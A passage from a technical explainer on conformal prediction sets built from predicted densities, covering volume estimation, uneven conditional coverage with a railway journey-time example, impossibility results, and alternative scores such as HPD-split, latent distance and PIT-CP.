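| 2 | 89.4% | 16.5 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 89.4% | 19.8 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 89.5% | 22.5 | 1.00 |

Moderate smoothing made the sets simpler and shorter, presumably because it removed false peaks. Heavy smoothing also removed real structure, and the sets became longer again.

Zheng and colleagues prove that smoothing the density cannot increase the number of ranges in the prediction set if the threshold stays fixed. Recalibrating after smoothing usually changes the threshold, however, and on a protein dataset the number of ranges increased. The original density was zero at so many calibration outcomes that the unsmoothed method returned the whole outcome range. Smoothing made the density positive at those outcomes, which made the sets informative again.

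In their full algorithm, the user states a desired number of ranges and chooses the smoothing width that produces the closest number on validation data. This step uses provisional thresholds from the calibration set, so the final score depends on calibration outcomes. Computing the provisional thresholds from part of the training data instead would preserve the coverage guarantee.

### Sets for several outcomes

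Suppose the operator wants a joint prediction set for demand in each of several regions. To test whether a particular combination of demands belongs to the set, the operator evaluates its log-density once and compares the NLL with q̂. In experiments by Dheur and colleagues, methods that draw samples for every case typically took 100 to 200 times as long to calibrate and test as methods that don't, such as the density score. The experiments also included colour images with 3,072 numbers each. Testing whether an image belongs to the set still takes one evaluation, although no one could list all the images in it.

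A joint normal density for d outcomes, with mean vector μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂, is one of the few cases with a simple description. The set is the ellipsoid

(y−μ̂)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹(y−μ̂) ≤ 2q̂ − d log(2π) − log det Σ̂

and it is empty if the right-hand side is negative. A mixture has no such formula unless the user scores by the largest component alone, which gives a union of ellipsoids. The limit on the number of separate pieces also fails in several dimensions. Two elongated normal densities that cross at an angle can have a third peak where their tails overlap, and *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* cites a proof that two components in d dimensions can have up to d+1 peaks.

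A grid works for two or three outcomes. With 100 values per outcome, it has 10,000 points for two outcomes, 100 million for four and a trillion for six.

### Estimating the volume

If the user only needs the size of the set, random points can replace the grid. The simplest method draws points uniformly from a region that contains the set and multiplies the region's volume by the share of points that pass the membership test. Amaral and colleagues used 20,000 points for their three-part compositions. With that many points, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points for a set that fills 5% of the possible area. The method becomes inefficient as the number of outcomes grows. A ball fills 79% of the smallest square around it in two dimensions, but only 0.25% of the smallest cube around it in ten.

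Dheur and colleagues draw K points Y₁, …, Y_K from the model's own density instead, and estimate the volume as

(1/K) Σ_k 1{s(x,Y_k) ≤ q̂} / f̂(Y_k|x)

where the indicator 1{·} is one if the point belongs to the set and zero otherwise. Dividing by the density corrects for drawing more points where it is high, so the estimate is unbiased. With the NLL score, no term can exceed e^q̂, because the density inside the set is at least e^(−q̂). The standard error is therefore at most e^q̂/(2√K). In a test with standard normal densities of various dimensions, 100 draws gave estimates close to the true volume on a logarithmic scale.

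Under the distance score, a normalizing flow's prediction sets are transformed balls. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) estimates their volume by drawing 1,000 points uniformly from the original ball, averaging the transformation's absolute Jacobian determinant at those points, and multiplying by the original ball's volume. This method does not work directly for the NLL score.

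### Convex optimisation and grids for Dirichlet densities

The shape of a particular density can narrow the search. For the Dirichlet regression of Amaral and colleagues, let w_j = μ_jφ − 1. The prediction set contains all compositions with

Σ_j w_j log y_j ≥ t

where t depends on q̂ and the predicted parameters but not on y. If every w_j is positive, the left-hand side is a concave function and the set is convex. The smallest value that each share takes in the set is then the solution of a convex optimisation problem.

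Amaral and colleagues reduce this problem to an equation with one unknown. For a fixed first share y₁, the left-hand side is largest when the other shares divide the remaining 1−y₁ in proportion to their weights w_j. Substituting these values leaves an inequality in y₁ alone, and its smaller root is the lowest possible first share. Repeating this for each share gives the flat-sided region that encloses the exact set. For three shares, this method took about 8 to 12 milliseconds per repetition in the correctly specified simulations.

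The enclosing region is too large, so a grid search then kept only the points inside it that satisfied the original condition. With a grid step of 0.005, the search took about 140 to 190 milliseconds.

They also compared this refinement with a grid over all possible compositions, for two values of the precision φ.

| Shares | φ | Grid inside the region (step 0.02) | Grid over all compositions (step 0.005) |
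|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 20 | 0.024 s | 0.110 s |
| 3 | about 100 | 0.016 s | 0.099 s |
| 4 | about 20 | 0.293 s | 15.5 s |
| 4 | about 100 | 0.105 s | 16.4 s |

The two grids have different steps, which exaggerates the benefit of restricting the search. Making the step four times smaller multiplies the number of points by about 16 for three shares and 64 for four. This alone could explain the speed-up in every row except the last, where the restricted search was about 156 times as fast. Restricting the grid should still help most when the set is small, because most points on a full grid then lie outside the set.

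### Sampling the boundary

When there are too many outcome variables for a grid, a sample of points from the set may be enough. The user can draw points from the model and keep those that pass the membership test. These points show typical members of the set, but few of them may lie near its boundary, where the extreme cases are.

Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, gives a way to generate boundary points without training another model. It starts from any outcome y and moves it along the gradient of the score until the score equals the threshold. The velocity is

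dy/dt = −λ(s(x,y) − q̂) ∇s(x,y) / ‖∇s(x,y)‖²

where ∇s is the gradient with respect to y and λ sets the speed. Points outside the set move inward and points inside it move outward. Dividing by the squared length of the gradient makes the difference between the score and the threshold shrink like e^(−λt), whatever the number of outcomes.

Harris chooses λ so that this difference falls to 10⁻⁶ at time 1, and approximates the path with 20 straight steps. If the initial difference is 1, λ is about 13.8 and each step removes roughly 70% of what remains. In experiments with outcomes that included two-dimensional random fields, the method reached this tolerance for all scores except two non-smooth ones, based on absolute errors and nearest neighbours respectively.

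The method requires a non-empty set, so with the NLL score the user should first check that the density reaches the cut-off somewhere. The convergence proof also assumes that the gradient is never zero away from the boundary, but it is zero at every smooth peak. If the density has several peaks, a path that starts near a minor peak below the cut-off can climb to that peak and stop outside the set. The user should therefore check the final score of every point and discard the points that did not converge. The remaining points may still miss part of the boundary, because their final positions depend on where they started. Harris starts from calibration outcomes, which keeps the samples realistic but does not guarantee that they reach every part of the boundary.

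## How coverage varies from input to input

The NLL score applies the same density cut-off, e^(−q̂), at every input. The outcomes above this cut-off hold most of the probability where the predicted density is tall and narrow, and less where it is low and wide. Coverage therefore varies with the input even if the fitted density is exactly right, as Ohn notes in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets* (2026). A better model or a larger calibration set does not solve this. Dheur and colleagues point out that the density score does not achieve conditional coverage even asymptotically.

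### Two equally common groups

Suppose a railway forecasts journey times on two equally common kinds of route. Journey times are normal, with a standard deviation σ of 1 minute on quiet routes and 4 minutes on busy ones. The model predicts the true density, the calibration set is very large, and α is 0.1. On a route with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the prediction set contains every y with

((y−μ)/σ)² ≤ A − 2 log σ

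where A = 2q̂ − log(2π) is the same for all routes. Marginal coverage of 90% requires A = 4.66, which corresponds to a density cut-off of 0.039 per minute. On busy routes the right-hand side falls to 1.89. The sets therefore extend 2.16 standard deviations from the mean on quiet routes, but only 1.37 on busy ones.

| Route | σ (min) | Coverage | Length (min) | Length for 90% coverage in each group (min) |
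|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 96.9% | 4.32 | 3.29 |
| Busy | 4 | 83.1% | 11.00 | 13.16 |
| Average | | 90.0% | 7.66 | 8.22 |

As in the earlier example with two kinds of days, the NLL sets are 7% shorter on average, but they exclude the true value more than five times as often on busy routes as on quiet ones.

The shape of the sets does not cause the variation in coverage. Ohn measures shape by how much more volume a set has than the smallest set with the same coverage at that input. Here the extra volume is zero for both kinds of route, because the intervals are highest-density sets of the true density.

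### A rare group with no coverage

Now suppose that 5% of journeys are on routes with engineering works, where the standard deviation is 20 minutes. The remaining journeys are still divided equally between quiet and busy routes.

| Route | Share | σ (min) | Coverage | Length (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 47.5% | 1 | 98.3% | 4.77 |
| Busy | 47.5% | 4 | 91.2% | 13.64 |
| Works | 5% | 20 | 0% | 0 |
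| Average | | | 90.0% | 8.75 |

The density on works routes peaks at 0.020 per minute, below the cut-off of 0.023, so every prediction set for those routes is empty. Coverage on the other routes is 94.7%, which brings overall coverage to exactly 90%. Covering 90% of journeys in every group would require intervals of 65.8 minutes on works routes and would raise the average interval length to 11.10 minutes.

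Raising the target coverage helps the works routes only gradually. They start to receive non-empty prediction sets at a target of about 91%, and at a target of 95% their coverage is still only 57%.

If marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, a group that makes up a share p of all cases has coverage of at least 1 − α/p, because the group's misses cannot exceed the total number of misses. With α = 0.1, this lower bound is 80% for a group with half of the cases and zero for any group with 10% or less.

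A similar problem occurs in classification. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) reports results for 1,081 plant species, many of them rare. Standard conformal sets contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species they included the correct species less than half the time. Using a separate threshold for each species raised coverage to at least 50% for every species, but increased the average set size to 780. Coverage here is calculated by true label, which is unknown at prediction time, whereas the railway example groups cases by their inputs.

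### Why one cut-off minimises the average size

Uneven coverage is a consequence of making the sets as small as possible on average. Let f be the true conditional density. The task is to choose a set C(x) for every input so as to minimise the average length of C(X), subject to P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ for the coverage constraint gives

E[∫_{C(X)} (1 − λf(y|X)) dy] + λ(1−α)

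The last term does not depend on the sets. The integral is smallest when C(x) contains the outcomes for which 1 − λf(y|x) is zero or negative, which are those with

f(y|x) ≥ 1/λ

There is only one coverage constraint and therefore only one λ, so the cut-off t = 1/λ is the same at every input. The solution uses the value of λ that makes marginal coverage exactly 1−α.

No other rule can reduce the total length of these sets without reducing marginal coverage. Suppose we remove some outcomes from the sets and add others while keeping marginal coverage at least as high. Every removed outcome has a density of at least t, and every added outcome has a density below t. The added outcomes must hold at least as much probability as the removed ones, so they must have at least as much total length.

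The multiplier λ is the rate at which average interval length increases with marginal coverage. In the example with two groups, λ is about 25.8 minutes, so raising marginal coverage by one percentage point adds about 0.26 minutes to the average length.

Requiring 90% coverage at every input replaces the single constraint with one for each input. Bach (2025) emphasises in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* that the multiplier must then depend on x. Le Bars and Humbert note that the shortest set at a fixed x is a density level set with its own cut-off. For 90% coverage in each group, the cut-offs would be 0.103 per minute on quiet routes and 0.026 per minute on busy ones. Moving some length from busy to quiet routes would then raise average coverage.

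### What happens with an estimated density

The derivation uses the true density. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that split conformal prediction with an estimated density reaches the same minimum in the limit, under these assumptions:

- The training, calibration and new cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the calibration set grows without limit.
- The true density is bounded.
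- The true density at a randomly drawn case, f(Y|X), has a continuous distribution.
- The total variation distance between f̂ and f, averaged over inputs, tends to zero. At each input, this distance is half the area between the two density curves.

With probability one, the average length of the sets is then at most the minimum in the limit, and their marginal coverage is at least 1−α.

The proof first shows that the scores converge. The average difference between the estimated and true densities at the outcomes that occur is at most twice the upper bound on f times the average total variation distance. The threshold then converges, and the probability of outcomes on which the estimated and ideal sets disagree goes to zero. Every outcome in the estimated sets has an estimated density above some positive level, so any extra length also goes to zero.

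The continuity assumption rules out cases where many outcomes have a density exactly equal to the cut-off. For example, if the outcome were uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, its density would be 1 throughout that range, so any cut-off would keep either the whole range or none of it.

The assumption about total variation is the hardest to meet in practice, because the training set must grow and the model must be flexible enough to learn the whole density. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not imply that coverage becomes more even across inputs. In the railway example, the sets converge to those in the tables, including the empty ones.

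### When the smallest average size is the right aim

Suppose the railway keeps a platform free for the prediction interval at a cost of 1 unit per minute, and pays a penalty of M units whenever a train arrives outside it. The expected cost of a journey is the interval's length plus M times the probability of a miss. This is the Lagrangian with λ = M, apart from a constant, so the expected cost is lowest when the interval consists of the arrival times with a density of at least 1/M. Bach uses the same trade-off between size and misses as a loss function.

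Even the empty sets make sense under this cost. In the example with works routes, the cut-off corresponds to a penalty of about 42.9 units. An interval with 90% coverage on a works route would cost 65.8 units and save only 38.6 units in expected penalties, so it is cheaper to leave the platform unreserved and pay the penalty.

The argument depends on every miss being equally harmful. In the example with two groups, trains that fall outside their interval do so by an average of 1.8 minutes on busy routes and 0.4 minutes on quiet ones. If the harm grows with the size of the error, using the same density cut-off for both groups leaves too much risk on the busy routes.

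The railway can average its costs over all journeys, but a passenger on a works route gains nothing from reliable forecasts elsewhere. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor uses prediction intervals with 95% marginal coverage to tell each patient how much a drug should lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if coverage among older patients were high enough to compensate. Each patient wants an interval that is reliable for people like them, so minimising average length is the wrong aim here.

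*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found, on real data, that methods which aggressively minimise set size often have worse conditional coverage.

### When the model misreports the noise

An error in the predicted standard deviation changes how coverage varies, even if the error is the same factor everywhere. Suppose the model has the right mean but predicts σ̂ = κσ. With r = (y−μ)/σ as the residual in true standard deviations, the score is

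s(x,y) = log(κσ√(2π)) + r²/(2κ²)

Setting this at or below q̂ and solving for r² gives

r² ≤ 2κ²(q̂ − log(κ√(2π))) − 2κ² log σ

The first term on the right is the same for every input, so the cut-off for the squared standardised residual is a constant minus 2κ² log σ. The cut-off falls as the noise increases, and κ² determines how quickly. Recalibration changes the constant but not this slope.

The following table gives the results for the two equally common groups, again with 90% marginal coverage.

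| κ | Coverage, σ = 1 | Coverage, σ = 4 | Average length (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.1% | 87.9% | 7.95 |
| 1 | 96.9% | 83.1% | 7.66 |
| 2 | 99.96% | 80.0% | 8.70 |

Overstating the noise makes coverage less even. It shrinks the term r²/(2κ²), so the score depends more on the predicted spread and less on how unusual the outcome is for its route. With κ = 2, coverage on busy routes is close to 80%, the minimum for a group containing half of all cases. The intervals also average more than the 8.22 minutes needed for 90% coverage in each group.

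Understating the noise makes coverage more even but slightly increases interval length. As κ approaches zero, the squared residual dominates the score, and coverage approaches 90% in both groups. The effect on a rare group can be large. With κ = 0.5, coverage on the works routes would be about 80% instead of zero.

After calibration, an overconfident model can have more even coverage across inputs than a correct one, so even coverage is not evidence that the predicted density is accurate.

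These results hold only if κ is the same at every input. Coverage becomes less even if the model understates the noise only where it is highest. For example, if the model is correct on quiet routes but predicts a standard deviation of 2 minutes instead of 4 on busy ones, coverage is 99.6% on quiet routes and 80.4% on busy ones.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Changing the score can make coverage more even, but no score can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution when the inputs are continuous. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues restate the result. In the version given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a method uses n independent cases to construct its sets, and has coverage of at least 1−α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. If no single input value has positive probability, then for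 every input x and every outcome y,

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1−α

The set at x must therefore include each possible outcome, however implausible, with probability at least 1−α. So for a numerical outcome, the set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α. This is no better than the useless procedure described earlier, which randomly returns either the whole number line or the empty set.

The proof adds a rare special case to the distribution. Suppose the railway has 1,000 past journeys, and let x be a particular input, such as an exact combination of departure time, temperature and wind speed. A second distribution matches the true one, except that with probability one in a million it produces x with a journey time of 10,000 minutes. Under this second distribution, x has positive probability and the journey time at x is always 10,000 minutes, so the method's set at x must contain that value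 with probability at least 90%. A sample of 1,000 journeys from it has less than a 0.1% chance of including the special case, and is otherwise indistinguishable from a sample from the true distribution. Under the true distribution, the method's set at x must therefore also contain 10,000 minutes at least 89.9% of the time. Making the special case rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as desired.

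The result applies to every distribution with continuous inputs, including smooth and simple ones. A method cannot return short prediction sets for well-behaved data and infinite ones only for difficult data, because a finite sample cannot rule out the difficult case.

Measured inputs are always rounded, so they are technically discrete. This does little to avoid the result when there are many input variables, because most combinations of values will never appear in the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work by Duchi and others that extends the result to inputs whose individual values have extremely small probabilities.

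### Coverage in every large subgroup

A weaker goal is coverage of at least 1−α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of cases. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 90% coverage in every subgroup containing at least 5% of cases. Aiming for marginal coverage of 1−αδ, or 99.5%, is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most 0.5%/5%, or 10%.

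This makes the sets much longer. In the example with works routes, their average length rises to 17.8 minutes, while sets with exactly 90% coverage in each of the three groups average 11.1 minutes.

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it guarantees this kind of coverage for every distribution. Let L(1−t) be the smallest possible average length for marginal coverage of 1−t when the true distribution is known. When no input value has positive probability, the average length of the method's sets is at least the minimum, over all c between 0 and 1, of

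(1−α)/(1−cα) · L(1−cαδ)

Setting c = 1 gives the length at 99.5% marginal coverage. Smaller values of c correspond to aiming for higher coverage and then randomly replacing some of the sets with empty ones. In the railway example, the minimum is at c = 1, so the bound is also 17.8 minutes. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 1 minute on every route, the bound would be 5.61 minutes, although an ordinary 90% interval, 3.29 minutes long, would have 90% coverage at every input.

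The bound is so high because the subgroups can be arbitrary. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee would also have to hold for any collection of input-outcome pairs with probability at least δ. One such collection is the 5% of journeys with the most extreme times for their route. The sets would have to contain the actual times for 90% of these journeys, which an interval of only plausible times cannot do.

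### What remains possible

The theorems do not rule out guarantees for subgroups chosen in advance. If the railway knows which routes are quiet, busy or affected by works, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each group and guarantee 90% coverage in each. The same approach works when the input takes only a few values, or when the user divides the input's range into fixed bins. Each threshold depends only on its own group's calibration points, so with 1,000 points in total, the threshold for the works routes would be based on only about 50.

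The subgroups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues consider all balls in the input space that contain at least a share δ of cases, so each ball represents a group of similar patients. Their method computes a threshold for each ball and, at a new input, uses the largest threshold among the balls that contain it. The guarantee holds for any family of subgroups, but the prediction sets stay reasonably small only if the family's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, is small compared with δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration points. For balls, the VC dimension is the number of input variables plus one. Computing the largest threshold may be difficult, and Barber and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for balls as an open problem.

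Assumptions about the distribution allow more. If the true density changes smoothly with the input, nearby cases provide information about coverage at x, and conditional coverage can approach 1−α as the data grow. Ohn shows that the largest coverage error over all inputs cannot generally shrink faster than

(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d))

for methods whose sets are not excessively large. Here n is the sample size, d is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the density. A value of β = 2 roughly means that its second derivatives are bounded. Ignoring constant factors, with β = 2 and n = 10,000, the expression is about 0.06 for one input and 0.37 for ten. Even with smooth densities, accurate coverage at every input therefore requires a great deal of data when there are many inputs.

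The impossibility theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. A method may still have nearly equal coverage at all inputs on a particular dataset. The classical regression interval is consistent with the theorem because its guarantee of coverage at every input holds only if the linear normal model is true.

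## Scores that make coverage more even

On the railway's busy routes, the log σ̂ term raises every NLL score by log 4, or 1.39, relative to quiet routes, so a single threshold produces more misses there. A score with the same distribution at every input avoids this problem.

*A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* calls such a score pivotal. For independent draws from one distribution, it proves that coverage is the same at every input, for every calibration size and every α, if and only if the score is pivotal. If the score is only roughly pivotal, coverage at x differs from marginal coverage by at most the largest gap between the score's distribution function given x and its overall distribution function. Only a constant score is pivotal for every distribution, so a useful score has to rely on the fitted density or on extra data. The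 remedies below keep the fitted density f̂ and the marginal guarantee.

### Dividing by the predicted spread

The scaled residual is

s(x,y) = |y − μ̂(x)| / σ̂(x)

If outcomes are normal with the predicted mean and standard deviation, this score has the same distribution at every input. It takes very little computation, and the prediction set is μ̂ ± q̂σ̂. It gives 90% coverage on both the quiet and the busy routes, with an average length of 8.22 minutes, compared with 7.66 for the NLL. If σ̂ is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the prediction set stays the same because the threshold q̂ changes by the inverse factor.

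Coverage with this score is uneven when the model's error varies with the input. If the model predicts a standard deviation of 2 minutes instead of 4 on busy routes and is right on quiet ones, coverage is 99.1% on quiet routes and 80.9% on busy ones. Coverage with the NLL is about as uneven, at 99.6% and 80.4%.

The scaled residual also ignores the shape of the density. In the smelter example, where demand clusters around 30 GW or 33 GW, the mean of 31.2 GW lies in the gap between the two peaks. If every day had this forecast, the 90% interval around the mean would be 4.39 GW long, whereas the two ranges of the highest-density set have a total length of 3.26 GW.

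### The HPD value

The HPD value is the probability that the model gives to outcomes at least as dense as y:

h(x,y) = ∫ f̂(y′|x) dy′, over all y′ with f̂(y′|x) ≥ f̂(y|x)

The HPD value is close to 0 at the highest peak and close to 1 in the tails. In the smelter example, it is 0.54 for demand of 30.5 GW and 0.996 for 31.5 GW.

Izbicki and colleagues use this score, written as one minus h, in their method HPD-split. The rest of the procedure stays the same. If the threshold is 0.95, the prediction set at each input is the model's 95% highest-density set. The density cut-off therefore changes with the input, and no set is empty if the threshold is above zero.

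When the density is correct, the HPD value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every input. To see this, fix x and let V = f(Y|x) be the true density at the random outcome Y. Let G(v) be the probability that V is at least v, so that the HPD value of Y is G(V). Suppose V takes no single value with positive probability. Then for any u between 0 and 1 there is a level t with G(t) = u. Apart from events of probability zero, the HPD value is at most u exactly when V is at least t, which has probability G(t) = u.

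For a normal density, the HPD value is 2Φ(|y−μ̂|/σ̂) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This increases with the scaled residual |y−μ̂|/σ̂, so the two scores give the same prediction sets. The extra computation for the HPD value is therefore worthwhile only for densities with other shapes.

This score requires an additional integral for every calibration case and every new case. In one dimension, a grid is enough to compute it. With several outcomes, the user usually draws K samples from the model and computes the share whose density is at least f̂(y|x). Too few samples can make the prediction sets unbounded. In the electricity example, the model's standard deviation is half the true one, and the correct threshold for 90% coverage is 0.999. With 100 samples per case, about 18% of calibration outcomes lie farther out than every sample and get a score of exactly 1. The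 threshold is then 1, and every prediction set is the whole number line. With the same model, the NLL score gives a set of ±3.29 GW.

Flat densities are also a problem because they produce ties. If the predicted density is uniform, every outcome has an HPD value of 1. Ohn handles ties by adding the probability strictly above the density level to a random share of the probability exactly at that level. The user draws one random number for each input and applies it to all candidate outcomes for that input.

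Izbicki and colleagues prove that HPD-split converges to the true highest-density sets, and that its conditional coverage approaches the target. The proof requires independent data, bounded outcomes and a density estimate that becomes accurate everywhere as the training set grows. The distribution of V must also be smooth, without a plateau near the relevant cut-off. If the density estimate stays inaccurate, only the marginal coverage guarantee still holds.

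### Adjusting the model's own cut-off

Let ĉ(x) be the density cut-off of the model's own highest-density set with probability 1−α. Sampson and Chan (2025), in *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets*, calibrate the difference

s(x,y) = ĉ(x) − f̂(y|x)

and return every outcome with f̂(y|x) ≥ ĉ(x) − q̂. Setting ĉ to zero everywhere gives the negative density, and hence the NLL sets. The user finds ĉ(x) by a root search, which Sampson and Chan describe as easier than the integration in HPD-split. The search has to be repeated for each α, whereas one set of HPD values serves all levels. If the density estimate is accurate, the adjustment q̂ is close to zero, so a large adjustment is a warning about the model.

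One simulation used the true density, 500 calibration points, and normal outcomes whose spread varied with the input. The proposed score gave much more even coverage than the negative density, with sets averaging 2.60 in length compared with 2.46.

Subtraction can fail badly when the model is overconfident. Suppose the railway's model predicts half the true standard deviation on both quiet and busy routes. The model's own cut-offs are then 0.206 per minute on quiet routes and 0.052 on busy ones. Reaching 90% marginal coverage requires lowering both by about 0.176. The cut-off on busy routes becomes negative, so the prediction set there is the whole number line and coverage is 100%. Coverage on quiet routes is 80%.

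Sampson and Chan describe infinite sets as a rare problem. They produced it deliberately with a 99% target and initial sets that aimed at only 98.5%, and 1.13% of the prediction sets were infinite. Dividing the density by ĉ(x) instead of subtracting removed the problem, and in their other comparisons the two versions gave nearly identical coverage. On the log scale, the division score is

s(x,y) = −log f̂(y|x) + log ĉ(x)

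This score is the NLL of the outcome minus the NLL at the edge of the model's own set. For normal densities, it gives the same sets as the scaled residual, so it restores 90% coverage on both kinds of route in the example, but division is the safer default.

Sampson and Chan's method also did well on a set of 74,950 galaxies, where the target was 80% coverage of redshift. It covered 79.9% of bright galaxies and 79.6% of faint ones, while HPD-split covered 86.5% and 73.2%. But HPD-split used a different density estimator and less training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the scores. Sampson and Chan expect HPD-split to give similar results with the same density.

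### Distance in latent space

If a normalizing flow matches the true conditional distribution, its latent variable z is standard normal at every input, so the distance ‖z‖ from the origin is pivotal. Computing this distance takes one inversion of the flow per case, without sampling or integration.

The disadvantage is that the sets cannot leave out a gap, because, as Dheur and colleagues note, a continuous flow turns the latent ball into a connected set. With one outcome, the set is the interval between two quantiles of the forecast. In the smelter example, it runs from the 5% quantile (29.31 GW) to the 95% quantile (33.58 GW). This 4.27 GW interval is about 31% longer than the highest-density set with the same coverage.

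### Separate thresholds for groups

The user can also keep the NLL and use the separate group thresholds described earlier, as long as the groups are defined without using the calibration outcomes. Good groups are hard to find when there are many inputs. In 20 dimensions, for example, few cases are close together, so groups based on ordinary distance have to be wide and may mix easy and hard cases.

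CD-split, by Izbicki and colleagues, groups inputs by the model's cut-off ĉ(x) instead. Two inputs can be far apart and still share a group if their densities have similar cut-offs. A refined version, CD-split+, clusters inputs by the whole distribution of density values that the model predicts at each input. For normal forecasts with equal standard deviations, this distribution is the same whatever the mean, so all inputs belong in the same group.

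Grouping can correct errors that the HPD value cannot. If the model predicts 2 minutes instead of 4 on busy routes, these routes still form a separate group, and their own threshold restores 90% coverage. If the model predicts 1 minute for both kinds of route, CD-split puts them in the same group.

Using more groups leaves fewer calibration points to set each threshold. In a simulation with two-peaked outcomes, Izbicki and colleagues found that coverage became more even as the number of groups rose to about 50, and less even after that. When the noise was the same everywhere, adding groups only made coverage worse.

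They also compared methods in four simulated settings with 20 inputs, most of them irrelevant. CD-split+ had the most even coverage in all four, slightly ahead of HPD-split, and the smallest average set size in most cases. Density estimates with lower error usually gave smaller sets and more even coverage, so it makes sense to improve the density estimate before trying more complicated calibration.

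### A comparison on 13 datasets

Dheur and colleagues tested nine conformal methods on 13 tabular datasets with 7,207 to 50,000 cases, 1 to 279 inputs and 2 to 16 outcomes. They used three base models: a normalizing flow, a random forest that predicts distributions, and a mixture of normals. The following table summarises the flow results for five of the methods. Results for the other two models were similar.

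| Score | Conditional coverage | Size of the sets | Samples for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative density (same sets as NLL) | among the four worst | smallest mean | no |
| HPD value | among the three best | smallest median of the three best | yes |
| Latent distance | among the three best | slightly larger than HPD | no |
| Distance to nearest sample (PCP) | among the four worst | often the largest | yes |
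| Rank of the PCP distance | among the three best | slightly larger than HPD | yes |

The last score, which Dheur and colleagues introduced, is the share of fresh samples from the model whose PCP distance is less than or equal to that of the outcome being scored. This makes the score roughly pivotal, as the HPD value does for the density. It works with any model that can produce samples. Without this step, PCP has the same weakness as the NLL, because the total volume of its balls has the same upper limit at every input.

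Prediction set sizes did not differ significantly among the three methods with the best conditional coverage. For users with an invertible model, latent distance offered even coverage with roughly as much computation as the NLL, because it avoids the 100- to 200-fold increase that comes with sampling.

### Errors that one threshold cannot correct

All these methods except separate thresholds depend on an accurate density for even coverage. Ohn analyses how much an inaccurate one costs. At a given input, let C* be the smallest set with coverage 1−α, let t be the true density at its edge, and let C be any other set, with coverage γ. Writing |C| for the volume of C, the excess volume is

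|C| − |C*| = (γ − (1−α))/t + (1/t) ∫ |f(y|x) − t| dy

where the integral is over outcomes that belong to only one of the two sets. The first term comes from wrong coverage and the second from misplaced outcomes. The formula follows from writing each volume as 1/t times the set's probability, minus 1/t times the integral of f − t over the set.

The latent set in the smelter example has exactly 90% coverage, so its first term is zero and its entire excess length of 1.00 GW comes from its shape. When coverage is wrong, the second term also includes a smaller contribution, on the order of the square of the coverage error.

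Errors in the density affect coverage more than they affect the shape term. If the largest density error is r, misplaced outcomes lie in a thin layer where the true density is within about r of the cut-off. The layer's volume and the loss per unit of volume are both roughly proportional to r, so the shape term is proportional to r². Under HPD-split, the coverage at x is the threshold plus the density error integrated over the prediction set. A single threshold can remove the average of this integrated error over inputs, but not its variation.

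For density estimates that smooth over nearby data, the integral averages out much of the random noise, but not the bias. Ohn proves that the coverage error of HPD-split with such an estimate can be of the order

(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d+m))

where n is the sample size, d the number of inputs, m the number of outcomes and β the smoothness of the true density. The best possible rate, given earlier, has no m in the exponent. With β = 2, three inputs and n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the best rate gives 0.14. The HPD-split expression gives 0.21 for two outcomes and 0.31 for five.

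### Estimating coverage in a second stage

Ohn's two-stage calibration reaches the faster rate by estimating the coverage of the model's highest-density sets from data. It splits the data into three parts, for fitting, regression and calibration:

1. Fit f̂ to the first part.
2. At each input x of interest, take the cases in the second part whose inputs are near x. Evaluate each of their outcomes Y_i under the forecast at x, and compute the weighted share with density at least t: Q̂(t) = Σ_i w_i(x) 1{f̂(Y_i|x) ≥ t}.
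3. Score an outcome y by Q̂(f̂(y|x)), after adjusting Q̂ so that it never increases with t and stays between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the threshold from the scores of the third part in the usual way.

The weights w_i(x) come from local regression and are larger for cases near x. The second step evaluates all the nearby outcomes under the same forecast, the one at x, so the candidate set stays fixed while the inputs vary. Its true coverage then changes with the input as smoothly as the true density does, however erratic f̂ is, so the coverage error reaches the faster rate even if f̂ never converges to the truth. In Ohn's illustration, a normal density fitted to two-peaked data gives 90% probability to a set that actually covers 98% of outcomes. The method detects this by counting nearby outcomes and picks a smaller set. The set still has the wrong shape, because a normal density cannot produce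 two separate ranges, one for each peak.

The method avoids integrating over outcomes, but it requires smoothness in the inputs and enough cases near each input. The fitted density also must not be flat over a range of likely outcomes, or there may be no cut-off that gives the desired coverage. For neural networks, Ohn adds a tiny fixed function of the outcome to break ties.

### Learning the distribution of the score

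The pivotal-score paper proposes a more general correction, PIT-CP. The user chooses any base score s and fits a model for its distribution at each input. The corrected score is

s̃(x,y) = F̂(s(x,y) | x)

where F̂(·|x) is the estimated distribution function of the base score at x. With the NLL as the base, the prediction sets are still highest-density sets of f̂, and only the cut-off at each input changes. The HPD value is the special case in which f̂ itself supplies the distribution of the score. PIT-CP learns that distribution from observed scores, so it can correct a standard deviation that is wrong only on busy routes.

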